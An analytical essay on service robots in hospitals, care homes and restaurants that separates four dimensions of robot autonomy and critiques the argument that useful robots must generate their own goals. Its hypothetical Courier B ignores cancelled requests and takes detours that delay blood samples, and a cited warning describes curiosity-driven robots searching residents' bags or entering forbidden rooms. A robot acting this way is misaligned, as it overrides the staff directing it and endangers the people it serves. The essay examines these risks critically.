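# How much autonomy service robots in care and hospitality actually need

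## Service robots now working in hospitals, care homes and restaurants

A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment outside industrial production. In hospitals such robots carry medicines and blood samples, in some care homes they patrol the corridors, and in restaurants they bring plates to the tables. Most do one kind of job in one building, when somebody asks. Some researchers argue that robots will be useful in such places only if they generate their own goals and keep learning without limit, while others think that bounded tasks set by people are enough. As background to that dispute, this section describes the robots and how much of each job a person still does.

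The usual definitions come from ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021). It defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. A service robot is a robot in personal or professional use that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment, such as handling items, giving guidance, serving food, surveillance and cleaning. Autonomy is the ability to perform intended tasks based on the robot's current state and sensing, without human intervention. A robot must therefore have some autonomy, and an arm that a person steers from a distance counts only as a "robotic device". The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, therefore calls the phrase "autonomous robot" redundant in *Definition Service Robots 2026*. It also notes that the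 2021 edition of the standard dropped the 2012 edition's exclusion of industrial automation from service robotics. Common usage still excludes industrial automation. Surgical robots are not service robots either, because ISO treats medical robots as a separate category.

### The main kinds

The simplest kind is the delivery cart, a motorised base with closed boxes or drawers and no arm. Aethon's TUG, for example, takes medicines from a hospital pharmacy to the wards, and a Chinese hospital bought the Zhisaila C2 to carry infusions. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes the C2's racks as holding four boxes each, so one trip can serve four departments. Delivery robots with an arm, such as Diligent Robotics' Moxi in hospitals, can also press an elevator button or open a door. Restaurants use tray carriers, open shelves on wheels. Bear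 Robotics' Servi+ takes food to the table and dirty dishes back, for about $1,000 a month. The magazine Communications of the ACM equates that to a wage of $2.75 an hour, which is correct only if the robot runs about twelve hours a day, every day.

Care homes use a more varied mix of robots. Monitoring devices watch residents or rooms from a fixed place or a patrolling base. Lifting aids support a resident's weight during the move from bed to chair, and some are frames that the caregiver wears. Companion robots talk, play or give reminders. Several of these machines have very little autonomy, and IFR deliberately includes non-autonomous devices in its care class because limited autonomy "might be required or desired" there. Humanoids are the newest type. In ISO's draft revision of its vocabulary (2025), the definition of a service robot is unchanged, and a humanoid is a robot with a body,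 head and limbs that looks and moves like a human.

### One errand, step by step

Two papers describe robot deliveries in enough detail to identify the parts involved. *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings with doors* (Schulze, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes running a robot with an arm in a three-storey German care home with 24 apartments. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (Valner, Masnavi and colleagues, 2022) describes sending a robot with blood samples from the intensive care unit to the laboratory at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia. Commercial delivery robots have much the same parts. *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems* (2024) lists apps for setting destinations, sensors and maps, links to the building's elevators and, in 30% of the robots,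 reliance on the vendor's cloud.

Before a robot's first errand, people have to give it a map. In Tartu, the team steered the robot through the corridors by remote control while it recorded its surroundings, then aligned the resulting map with the hospital's floor plan. They advise checking such maps for false obstacles in the middle of hallways. The care home's map also included the width and opening direction of each door, the position of the elevator buttons, and a list of destinations. A neural network trained on pictures of doors found the doors and handles in the camera images, while people entered the layout of the button panels and the shape of the handrails by hand. Mapping the whole building took a few hours.

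In both places, the robot ran an errand only when a person requested it. Users in the care home filled in a web page hosted on the robot's own computer, since the wireless connection could fail inside the elevator. In Tartu, a medical worker pressed a button on the robot's touchscreen, put the samples in a bin and pressed again to confirm that everything was in.

The robot must then know where it is. The care-home robot had two lidars, laser scanners that measure the distance to surrounding surfaces. Its software used Monte Carlo localisation, a standard method that involves no machine learning. The program keeps a large set of guesses about the robot's position and checks how well the latest scan fits the map for each one. It drops the guesses that fit badly and makes copies of those that fit well. In an earlier test on a similar robot, the error was within 7 cm. That is accurate enough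 for a corridor but not for a door handle, so near doors and elevator panels the program refined its estimate using positions from trained detectors.

Route planning is also ordinary programming. One planner searches the map for a path to the destination, and another chooses the robot's next movements. The software switches to a door routine if the path crosses a closed door, and to an elevator routine if the destination is on another floor.

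A robot that works among visitors cannot count on them knowing how to behave around it. Robots in IFR's class for such settings must react safely to unsafe behaviour, for example by slowing down or stopping. The care-home robot had obstacle sensors and a force limit on its arm, and it halted completely when the force exceeded a set threshold. Programming such a stop is simple, but deciding what the robot should do next is harder, because the software could not easily distinguish an intended push on a door from accidental contact with something else. Valner and colleagues' fleet software could not detect a congested hallway and have the robot wait out of the way until it cleared, and they concluded that staff must be able to halt the robot and move it aside.

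The two teams' solutions differ most for doors and elevators. The Tartu team adapted the doors rather than the robot. One door needed a key card and the other a hand waved at a sensor, so the team built small motorised devices that, on command from the fleet software, swiped the card or moved a sheet of plastic to trigger the sensor. This worked for a trial, but the devices ran out of power and left a key card exposed.

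Schulze and colleagues had the robot open doors and operate elevators with its arm. For a door, a small neural network located the hinge and handle in the laser scan, and the robot then followed a hand-designed sequence of movements scaled to the door's width. For the elevator, another network recognised 16 classes of button, and the software matched the results to the known panel so that the robot could press a button the network had missed. The robot let waiting passengers go ahead, entered only an empty cabin (the door stayed open for six seconds) and tracked the floors by timing the elevator's acceleration and braking. It used learning to recognise doors and buttons, but people programmed its actions. After three failed attempts at a door, the robot needed a person's help. It could not use doors that close by themselves, because its single arm could not hold the door while it drove through.

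Someone has to unload the robot at its destination. The Tartu robot displayed a request to empty the bin and waited for a worker to confirm on the touchscreen, and laboratory staff had to leave the laboratory to do it. In a simulation of a German university hospital, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026, *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*) assumed that delivering a blood sample by robot takes staff a minute for loading, about two minutes for coordination, just under a minute for receiving the sample and two minutes for cleaning afterwards. That adds up to nearly six minutes, not counting anyone's walk to the robot. A person who carries the sample by hand also has to load it and hand it over, so the robot mainly saves the walk in between.

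After the worker confirmed, the Tartu robot drove back to the intensive care unit and stood idle until the next request. Charging can follow an equally simple rule, as in Siwek and Świetlicka's model, where a robot goes to a charger when its battery falls below 25%.

### How many there are

The best-known count of service robots comes from IFR's annual survey of suppliers. According to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, meaning robots for trained operators, worldwide in 2025. Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics. That figure includes hospital carts, restaurant tray carriers and warehouse robots, and the release does not separate them. IFR's "hospitality" group covers food preparation, guides, information desks and telepresence, so its total is not the number of robot waiters.

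Care is a much smaller market. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) registered only 536 sales of care-at-home robots in 2024. This class covers walking aids and feeding arms, including those in retirement homes, but not companion robots, which are counted separately. idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026) notes that humanoids appeared in the yearbook for the first time in 2026, with about 7,000 full-size machines sold in 2025. IFR adds that most of their current applications are specialised and often need a teleoperator, a person who controls the robot from a distance.

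These figures count robots sold and do not show how many are still in use. The closest count of robots in use is the fleet that customers rent as a service, which IFR put at more than 24,500 in 2024 across all professional uses. The 2025 sales figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry. Because the sample changes each year, IFR strongly discourages comparing one yearbook with another.

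### Grades of evidence

The evidence for what these robots achieve varies widely in strength, and manufacturers' counts are the weakest. Bear Robotics has sold more than 10,000 robots, according to Communications of the ACM, and other companies advertise the number of deliveries completed. These totals show that the robots have customers and run repeatedly, but they usually omit how many attempts failed and how often a person had to help.

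Activity counts can mislead, even when researchers collect them. *Performance Review of Intelligent Guidance Robot at the Outpatient Clinic Setting* covers a guide robot that had 25,526 encounters with visitors over 20 days in November 2019. The robot gave an answer in about half of them and told visitors to ask the nursing staff in the rest. The study counted any answer as a success, whether or not it was correct. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* reports 641 patrol rounds and 327.8 hours of autonomous operation over two months in a care centre. These totals are decent evidence of endurance, but they don't show that the patrols caught anything a nurse would have missed.

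Staff surveys and interviews reveal problems that the counts miss, such as extra work, annoyance and robots that staff quietly stop using. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* reviewed 40 studies of robots in hospitals, and in ten of them staff felt the robots had not had the expected impact. One employee had given up on them: "If I want something done, I will do it myself." Such opinions explain why a working robot goes unused, but they are a poor measure of the time it saves. They also vary by ward. Siwek and Świetlicka cite an early study by Mutlu and Forlizzi in which one hospital unit welcomed a delivery robot and another resented the same machine, depending on workload and interruptions.

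Field studies that log failures are the most useful evidence of how much a robot can do alone. Schulze and colleagues sent a supervisor along with their robot to note every irregularity. In the care home it completed 88.6% of 79 tasks, 94.8% of 115 door openings and 93.2% of 44 elevator rides. They observe that the success rate of a whole task is the product of the success rates of its parts. An average task involved about one and a half doors and half an elevator ride, which at those rates gives 89%, close to the measured result. The robot therefore failed about one task in nine, even though it was quite reliable at each step. Twice, in a university building where the team ran the same tests, the robot had lost its position, did not register that the elevator had opened, and kept calling it until a person stepped in. Such studies are weak evidence in one respect because they are small, usually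 covering one robot in one or two buildings with its developers close by. They also don't show whether the building is better off with the robot than without it.

*Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a systematic review, reports that the TUG cut a hospital pharmacy's average time from receiving an order to sending it out by 29.6% and saved an estimated $14,100 a year in technicians' time. But nurses had to take over sorting and storing the medicines from the technicians, and a study that measures only the pharmacy would count that transferred work as a saving. A seven-month field study on a nuclear medicine ward, which Siwek and Świetlicka summarise, found that a delivery robot with a communication app had no direct effect on nurses' walking distances or stress.

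Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation replays 33,079 recorded transport requests with and without robots, and average lateness was lowest with human transport. The comparison is clean, but some of its inputs are assumed, and the hospital's transporters have time to spare because they spend only about a fifth of their time on deliveries.

The strongest design is an economic study that compares workplaces with robots to similar ones without them, as economists have done for nursing homes. Few such studies exist, and Silvera-Tawil (2024) found in *Robotics in Healthcare* that large studies in real settings were still needed to show economic, social and health effects. A careful comparison also has to rule out other explanations, since a home that buys robots may already have had more money or better managers. The result is an average across the robots that buyers chose, so it may not show whether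 a more autonomous robot would have done better.

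## What "autonomy" means for a robot

A "more autonomous" delivery robot could call for help less often, plan its own route, choose its own errands, or keep learning after the engineers have left. Research on robots often fails to distinguish these properties. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers and found that 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of these autonomy meant, at least in part, that no human operator was involved.

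Loose use of the word "autonomy" makes findings seem to contradict each other. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy made people trust a robot more, and another in which it made them trust it less. They explain that the first study seems to have measured how rarely people intervened, while the second seems to have measured the robot's cognitive abilities, so both findings can be correct.

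### Four dimensions

Execution autonomy is how far a robot completes an assigned task without human help. Researchers can measure it by counting how often somebody had to step in, or by timing how long a person can ignore the robot. Either figure holds only for a particular task and place. Schulze and colleagues' care-home robot did most of its errands alone, but it had no execution autonomy at a self-closing door. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi likewise treats autonomy as relative, saying that an agent is autonomous from somebody or something, for a certain goal, in a certain context.

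Choice of means is how much people let the robot decide, while it runs, about how to reach its goal. Kim and colleagues call this "non-deterministic autonomy". A program that specifies one metre forward, a left turn and another metre forward leaves the robot nothing to decide, while an instruction to navigate to a goal leaves it the whole route. The amount can change within a single errand. For example, the care-home robot planned its own path down the corridor but opened doors with a hand-designed sequence. Kim and colleagues admit that nobody knows quite how to measure this. One could count the "if" statements in the code, but the code still determines what the robot does in any given situation. A rougher test is whether the people who wrote the instructions could have listed the movements in advance.

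*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines a goal as a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment. A robot chooses its goals to the extent that something inside it, rather than a request or a list, determines which states it pursues. Goals it works out only as steps in an assigned errand, such as opening a door to reach the ward, don't count. The highest level of goal choice is self-motivation, in which a robot generates its own goals from built-in drives such as curiosity.

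The fourth dimension is learning: how far a robot's own experience in use changes what it can do. The care-home robot's neural networks learned to recognise doors before it started work, so they count here only if they keep changing in use. The highest level is open-ended learning, which continues without an assigned task or a fixed end point. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, complain that very few of the papers with the term in their title define it. They reduce it to one property, which is that the process keeps producing things an observer considers novel, such as skills or goals, over an infinite horizon. Strictly, no finite trial can show that a robot's learning meets this definition, so the label describes what the robot's designers intended.

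Learning and choice of goals are easy to confuse because the same research programme usually pursues both. It relies mainly on intrinsic motivation, a learning signal that rewards novelty, surprise or growing competence, regardless of what a user wants done. Many researchers use this signal to make a robot set itself goals to practise, but Sigaud and colleagues also allow external guidance to drive open-ended learning. A robot that kept learning indefinitely from tasks set by a teacher would be high on learning and low on choice of goals. A robot with a few fixed drives and no learning would keep generating its own goals without getting better at reaching them.

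### What the published scales measure

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. In its usual wording it has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. Afterwards, it always informs the person at level 7, does so on request at level 8, and does so only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

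The levels measure who makes a decision and what chance the other party has to see or stop it, not where the goal came from. The care-home robot halted without asking anybody when the force on its arm passed a threshold. For that one decision, it belongs near the top of the scale, as does a fuse that cuts the current when it gets too high.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale of automation with four, for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A bed sensor in a care home, for instance, may collect and analyse data all night while a nurse decides what to do and does it. The model is meant to help designers choose what to automate and how far, on the premise that automation changes people's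 work as well as replacing some of it. It improves on a single scale, but all four functions serve a job that somebody has already chosen, and "deciding" means selecting an action for that job.

Beer, Fisk and Rogers adapted these ideas to robots in 2014. They ask who does the sensing, the planning and the acting (the person, the robot or both), and they arrange the combinations into ten levels from manual operation to full autonomy. The blood-sample robot in Tartu fits a level near the top that they call executive control, where a person gives a high-level goal and the robot does the rest. A robot that works alone but asks for a person when it gets stuck falls lower, among several kinds of shared control.

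Beer, Fisk and Rogers's definition of autonomy, which Kim and colleagues quote, covers goals "either given to or created by the robot". It therefore doesn't distinguish between robots that are given goals and robots that create their own, which is the distinction at issue in the dispute over service robots. This is reasonable for their purpose, since how often a person must deal with a robot depends on who controls it and much less on where its goals originated. But it means their scale can't be used to find out whether a robot needs goals of its own. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study from 2026, still uses the definition to contrast a teleoperated robot, which occupies a person for the whole task, with a delivery robot that a person instructs and checks at intervals. IEEE's *Service robots* likewise grades autonomy from partial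 to full by how much an operator monitors and intervenes.

Even Kim and colleagues' taxonomy, with six forms of autonomy, doesn't isolate the choice of goals. The nearest form is "intentional autonomy", a sense of the word used in only three of the papers they reviewed. It requires a robot to represent its goal internally and act towards it. They associate it with a robot's internal goals, but one of their examples is a robot that selects its moves to win a game, a goal people gave it. They put setting goals under a different form, "cognitive autonomy", along with reasoning, learning and understanding other people's feelings.

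Reviews of robots in care have started to divide autonomy into parts. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* looks at which of a robot's functions designers automate and which they leave to people. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting clinical autonomy on four linked dimensions, one of which covers who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable. Reports would then record who sets the goals, but under the same dimension as approval, override and accountability.

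### Accounts that put goals first

Separate work on software agents treats the origin of goals as central to autonomy. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguished executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy is free in how it pursues a goal, while one with motivational autonomy has goals of its own. In the 2011 talk he called motivational autonomy the complete, deep or true form.

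Luck and d'Inverno reach a similar position through a series of definitions. An object is anything with attributes and possible actions. An agent is an object with a goal, which may be somebody else's. A cup is therefore an agent while it holds a person's coffee, but only an object when it serves no purpose. If every agent took its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own. Luck and d'Inverno call these agents autonomous and define them as agents with motivations, which are desires or preferences that can give rise to goals without being goals themselves. Greed, in their example, does not describe a state of the world, but it can produce the goal of robbing a bank.

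Luck and d'Inverno treat autonomy in this sense as all or nothing. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe contrast it with the more common view of autonomy as independence, which comes in degrees. They accept independence as a useful approximation in practice but deny that the two are the same, because an agent does not lose its autonomy by needing help with a particular goal. By this standard, a curiosity-driven robot is still autonomous when it is stuck behind a chair, and a hospital cart does not become autonomous by never getting stuck.

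Luck and d'Inverno's own example of an autonomous robot shows a weakness in the standard. The robot works on a car production line and has three motivations: achievement (fixing tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). If its battery runs low, it drops the tyres and generates the goal of recharging, and if it is about to overheat, it generates the goal of pausing. But Siwek and Świetlicka's simulated delivery robot also goes to recharge when its battery is low. If hunger makes the first robot autonomous, it is hard to see why a charging rule doesn't do the same for the second, and many carts already in service would then count as self-motivated.

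A stricter criterion is whether a drive can produce goals that people did not list beforehand. The charging rule has only one possible output, which a programmer wrote. Curiosity meets the criterion because the goals it produces depend on what the robot finds. This holds even though engineers installed the drive. Castelfranchi's catalogue of where goals come from includes inborn ones, whether from evolution or from a designer, and people do not create their own drives either.

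A robot can have its own goals and still be obedient. In what Castelfranchi calls goal adoption, an agent X comes to have a goal because it believes that another agent, Y, has it, and keeps the goal only as long as that belief lasts. X needs a motive for doing so. It may want Y to succeed for Y's sake, expect something in return, or share the aim. Following an order also counts as adoption, provided X could have refused. A goal that a programmer writes in directly, and that X cannot refuse, is not adopted. So a self-motivated courier robot could carry out every order it received, but it would do so for its own motives, unlike a courier that simply runs a queue of requests.

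### Four robots scored by hand

Four imagined robots can illustrate the four dimensions. The first is a cart that follows a marked line between a pharmacy and one ward and stops if something blocks the way. The second is a vacuum cleaner that maps a flat, cleans it on a schedule and returns to its dock. A person in another room drives the third robot using a camera and a joystick. The fourth is a laboratory arm at a table of objects. It sets itself goals, such as making a block slide, and practises those on which it is improving fastest. Researchers put back whatever it knocks to the floor.

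Scores run from 0 to 2. A score of 0 means people do the thing being scored or have fixed it in advance. A score of 1 means the robot does part of it, or does it within limits that people wrote down. A score of 2 means the robot does it by itself.

| Robot | Execution autonomy | Choice of means | Choice of goals | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-route cart | 2: finishes most runs alone | 0: one marked line | 0: one assigned trip | 0: same on its last day as on its first |
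| Robot vacuum cleaner | 2: cleans the assigned area alone | 1: plans its path within a fixed routine | 1: switches between cleaning and charging by rule | 1: updates its map |
| Remotely driven robot | 0: idle without its driver | 0: the driver decides each movement | 0: the driver's goals | 0: only the driver improves |
| Curiosity-driven arm | 1: needs no driver, but may fail at any task a person sets | 2: finds its own movements | 2: generates goals nobody listed | 2: designed to keep adding skills |

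Some of these scores are debatable. The vacuum cleaner drops to 1 on execution if its owner has to carry it from room to room, which Kim and colleagues class as shared autonomy. The arm's first score is the hardest to settle. The arm would do very well on a scale of operator involvement, since nobody operates it. But execution autonomy concerns assigned tasks, and a robot that has spent a month learning to slide blocks may not be able to fetch a cup when asked.

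A robot's autonomy, on any of the dimensions, is different from the range of jobs it can do. The rows add up to 2 for the cart, 5 for the vacuum cleaner, 0 for the remotely driven robot and 7 for the arm. These totals are useless to a hospital, because the cart delivers medicines and the arm does not. Operator involvement alone is no better a guide, because it puts the cart and the arm together at the top although they have almost nothing else in common. The remotely driven robot scores zero on all four dimensions but may be the most useful, since its driver can take it through doors and around obstacles that would stop the cart.

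The separate columns also help to diagnose failures. The care-home robot would score 2, 1, 0 and 0, with the 1 given for its scripted door routine. It failed at self-closing doors because it lacked a second arm, which is a shortfall in the first column that new goals would not have fixed. A robot's breakdowns are evidence that it needs self-motivation only if they belong in the third column.

### Two couriers

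Suppose a hospital buys two delivery robots with the same body, sensors and map. Courier A takes its goals from a queue of requests. Courier B has a drive, an internal reward for getting better at predicting how doors, elevators and people behave. It accepts requests only because deliveries have so far given it the most to learn. For a year, both robots make the same kinds of deliveries by the same routes and at the same speed.

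This is possible in principle, and Luck and d'Inverno's formalism shows why. They describe an ordinary agent's actions with a function *f* of its goals, perceptions and environment. For an autonomous agent they use a larger function *F*, which takes the agent's set of motivations *m* and returns a function of the ordinary kind, so that *f* = *F*(*m*). As long as *m* stays the same, courier B runs on one particular *f*, and an engineer could in theory have programmed courier A with that same *f*. They therefore say that one can regard an autonomous agent as a non-autonomous one that is continually re-created. The two couriers can differ only if B's motivations change, or if they meet a situation in which *F*(*m*) and A's program produce different actions.

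In practice, couriers A and B would probably face a situation within a year in which they behave differently. On a quiet night, A stays where it is, as the Tartu robot did between requests, while B has a reason to explore. They would remain indistinguishable only if the queue were never empty or B needed every gap for charging.

During that year the hospital gets the same service from both robots. The nurses load and unload the same boxes, the intervention logs match, and both robots are at the same level on Beer, Fisk and Rogers's scale. But the hospital can predict and control A more easily than B. Staff can forecast what A will do next month from next month's requests, while for B they also need to know the state of its drive, which isn't in the delivery logs. They can give A a new job by changing its queue, but B will need the job to be made rewarding or its drive altered. Safety reviewers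 can work through a list of errands for A, but for B they have to consider anything the drive might lead to. The hospital takes on these uncertainties on the first day, even if they cause no problems for a year.

The two robots might first behave differently on an ordinary day, when nothing in the building has changed. Luck and colleagues point out that if an agent's response changes while its external situation stays the same, the cause must lie in its internal state. B's reward comes from improving its predictions, so the better it knows the corridors, the less reward it gets from each delivery. Eventually a detour past the building site will bring more reward than the trip to the laboratory, and the blood samples will be late. A new wing would make the difference visible sooner, and a cancelled order might too. If a nurse withdraws a request while both robots are halfway down the corridor,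 A turns back, but B may carry on because it still has its own reason for making the trip.

A hospital could therefore tell the couriers apart without waiting a year, by giving them no requests for an afternoon and by cancelling a few errands partway through.

The difference between A and B matters to the hospital only if the two robots would act differently in some situation. B's drive is also a program, and an engineer could give A rules for exploring when idle and for spending less time in familiar corridors, so one could object that the distinction is only a matter of description. But such rules cover only the situations that somebody thought of. In other situations, A stops or calls for a person, while B does something that nobody asked for. Self-generated goals are justified only if what B does then is useful often enough to outweigh the late blood samples.

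## The argument that useful robots must set their own goals and keep learning

It would be worth accepting late blood samples from Courier B, the delivery robot with a drive of its own, if hospitals kept producing situations that no engineer had thought of. Several researchers in developmental robotics, which models robot learning on the way children learn, believe that real workplaces do this. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, call autonomy "an essential component to ensure versatility and adaptability", by which they mean open-ended learning guided by intrinsic motivation and goals that the robot generates itself. Sigaud and colleagues, a group that includes Baldassarre and Duro, think robots are rare in everyday life because engineers design their behaviour around expected situations, so the robots cannot handle any others. Cartoni, Cioccolini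 and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, say that homes, offices and workshops pose challenges that are "impossible to foresee at design time". *A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots* has the boldest wording, calling the ability to cope with changing tasks without relying on prior knowledge a "key prerequisite" for using such systems in the real world.

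In *What AIs are not Learning (and Why)* (Stefik, 2024), the computer scientist Mark Stefik argues that robots lack the general skills for home care, nursing assistance and housework because nobody trains them by letting them do real tasks among people. His main example is feeding a strawberry to someone who cannot use their arms. The robot has to judge whether the berry is ripe, whether the stem is off, and how hard to press the fork so that the fruit neither squashes nor rolls off the plate. It must then notice whether the person is swallowing, talking or about to hiccup, and decide what to do if a fly lands on the food. Stefik adds that the list is incomplete and that the next client will have different disabilities.

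Stefik and Bob Price had already proposed raising robots in stages in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2023). The robots would start with some innate abilities, develop others by experimenting, and acquire the rest by learning from and working with people. Owners could spread the cost of training by copying a trained robot. Self-set goals matter in the experimenting stage, but in much of the plan, as in an apprenticeship, someone else decides what comes next. The proposal therefore supports learning from experience more strongly than it supports self-motivation.

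The same is true of the best-known hospitality example. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical robot that greets hotel guests by name. When it sees a guest it doesn't recognise, it asks for the name, takes a few pictures and learns the face. Liu and colleagues want the robot to do this on its own initiative while it works, without engineers retraining it, and they call such learning self-motivated. The robot keeps learning, but it hardly chooses its own goals, because the hotel gave it the job of greeting guests and it ignores anyone without luggage as irrelevant.

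### How a robot without a task decides what to practise

Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, contrasts intrinsic motivations with extrinsic ones, which for a robot measure how far it has achieved its user's goals. The three main classes of intrinsic motivation work differently:

- Novelty-based motivation compares what the robot observes with what it has in memory and rewards the unfamiliar, such as a walking frame of a type it has never seen.
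- Surprise-based motivation rewards errors in the robot's predictions. A familiar door that swings the wrong way is surprising without being novel.
- Competence-based motivation rewards improvement at reaching a goal, for example when the robot's success at grasping a cup rises from three tries in ten to five.

All three signals tend to fade permanently once the robot has learned what there is to learn, as with courier B in familiar corridors, whereas the need to recharge comes back every day.

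The benefit of intrinsic motivation comes later, when someone needs a skill the robot has learned, so it is hard to measure. Researchers therefore divide the robot's life into two phases. In the intrinsic phase, the robot explores without an assigned task. In the extrinsic phase, they give it tasks drawn at random from the same environment and use its average performance to measure how well it explored. Baldassarre and Duro's group admits that the phases usually overlap in practice.

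The aim of the intrinsic phase can be put as a formula. For a finite list of goals, it is to find the controller settings *θ* that maximise

Σ *τ*(*g*) × *R*(*g*, *θ*)

where *τ*(*g*) is the probability that a user will ask for goal *g*, and *R*(*g*, *θ*) is how well the robot can be expected to do at it with those settings. In words, the robot should prepare for the best average performance over all the goals a user might later set.

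Suppose a robot arm in a care home has twelve hours to practise before the residents start using it. It can learn to hand over a cup, pick up a dropped walking stick and stack blocks. Its success rate at each task is zero without practice, 50% after four hours, 70% after six and 90% after twelve. The table gives its expected success rate for three ways of spending the time and three patterns of requests. All the numbers are invented.

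| Practice | All three requested equally | Cup and stick equally, blocks never | Cup 80%, stick 10%, blocks 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours on each | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 hours on the cup, 6 on the stick | 47% | 70% | 63% |
| 12 hours on the cup | 30% | 45% | 72% |

Each way of practising is best for one pattern of requests. A competence-driven robot would end up in the top row whatever the residents wanted. Its progress at any one skill slows with practice, so if it always works on the skill that is improving fastest, it keeps switching and gives each about the same time. Equal practice is the right choice if nobody knows what the residents will ask for. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues build this ignorance into their objective by drawing the goals from all those possible in the environment. A care home that knows its residents mostly want drinks would do better to tell the robot that.

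### The argument in four steps

Put together, these papers amount to the following argument:

1. The settings in which service robots work vary without limit.
2. Designers cannot foresee that variation.
3. Only learning driven by self-generated goals prepares a robot for what nobody foresaw.
4. Useful robots therefore need to set their own goals and keep learning.

The argument assumes that the situations a robot meets vary without limit. Machine learning theorists have a general version of this premise, the "big world hypothesis". Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describe a small agent that cannot store everything in a much bigger world, and so must keep choosing what to take in, retain and discard. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) proves that a larger computer would not remove this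 limit for an agent that is itself part of the world it has to model. Whatever its capacity, such an agent is in the same position as one that sees only part of an environment with infinitely many states.

But a theorem about the whole world is little help in judging how much of its variation matters to one job. The care home where Schulze and colleagues tested their robot was presumably as unpredictable as any other, yet 16 classes of elevator button were enough for the robot to ride between floors. People can also choose to use robots for jobs and in buildings where little varies. Stefik's strawberry example is the best reply, because the variation in feeding comes mostly from the person eating, and a care home can't standardise its residents. The premise seems right for hands-on care but much weaker for carrying boxes.

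Engineers can prepare a robot for situations they haven't foreseen. The robot may only need to notice that something is wrong and have a fallback, such as stopping or calling a member of staff. For example, a rule to call for help after three failed attempts to get through a door covers causes of failure that nobody imagined. Engineers can also study failures after delivery and send out an update.

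But noticing can itself be difficult. Liu and colleagues point out that their greeter must distinguish a guest from a delivery driver or a dog before it can choose a response, which already takes broad knowledge of the world. Fallbacks also vary in quality, since stopping is a nuisance when a cart does it in a corridor but dangerous when a feeding robot has a fork in somebody's mouth. The person who takes over may also struggle. Stefik reports that clients with severe disabilities can need 45 minutes to eat a single bite when they steer the feeding robot themselves. So designers do fail to foresee some situations, but how much this matters depends on how often the robot needs help and how much time, effort and risk that help involves.

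**Self-generated goals.** This is the weakest step because of the word "only". Robots can also get new abilities from teachers, other robots' data or large pretrained models. Liu and colleagues' greeter learns faces nobody had foreseen while its job stays fixed, and Stefik and Price rely on teaching for much of what their robots would know. A defender can answer that teachers are expensive and teach only what somebody has already found necessary, while a robot that has explored may have the skill before anyone asks for it. That is a good reason to let robots explore, but it doesn't show that exploring is the only way to prepare them, or that it prepares them for everything. Sigaud and colleagues themselves note that mastering every possible task could take infinite time.

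The argument also relies on two meanings of "useful". Its premises are most plausible for robots that would do what a human carer does, but its conclusion covers all useful robots, and a cart that takes medicines down one corridor is useful too, if modestly. A presidential column of the Association for Psychological Science similarly argues that a big part of intelligence is the ability to set goals and to change them when the world changes. That may well be true of intelligence, but a hospital buys a cart to make deliveries, which it can do without setting its own goals.

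The argument still supports the narrower conclusion that a robot with anything like a carer's range of tasks has to learn a great deal, perhaps some of it after it starts work. Whether it must also choose its own goals remains open.

### Irrelevant novelty and the purpose framework

The main defect of open-ended learning robots, as the people who build them acknowledge, is that they "get hooked on any possible experience deemed interesting", in the words of Baldassarre and colleagues, and end up with shallow skills that their users don't need. For example, if the arm in the care home could learn a hundred things instead of three and split its twelve hours equally among them, it would spend about seven minutes on each, and its success rate at any of them would be below 2%.

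Baldassarre and colleagues explain that the problem hardly appears in a simplified laboratory, where there is so little to learn that the robot's skills will probably match later requests. In a real building, the things it could learn are potentially unbounded. This is a difficulty for the argument, because a more varied setting strengthens the case that designers can't foresee everything but also makes free exploration less likely to teach the robot what a user needs.

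A robot guided only by intrinsic motivation could do worse than waste time. Baldassarre and colleagues also warn that it might search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. In a care home, the bag and the room belong to residents who may be unable to object, and a single such incident could be enough to get the robot removed.

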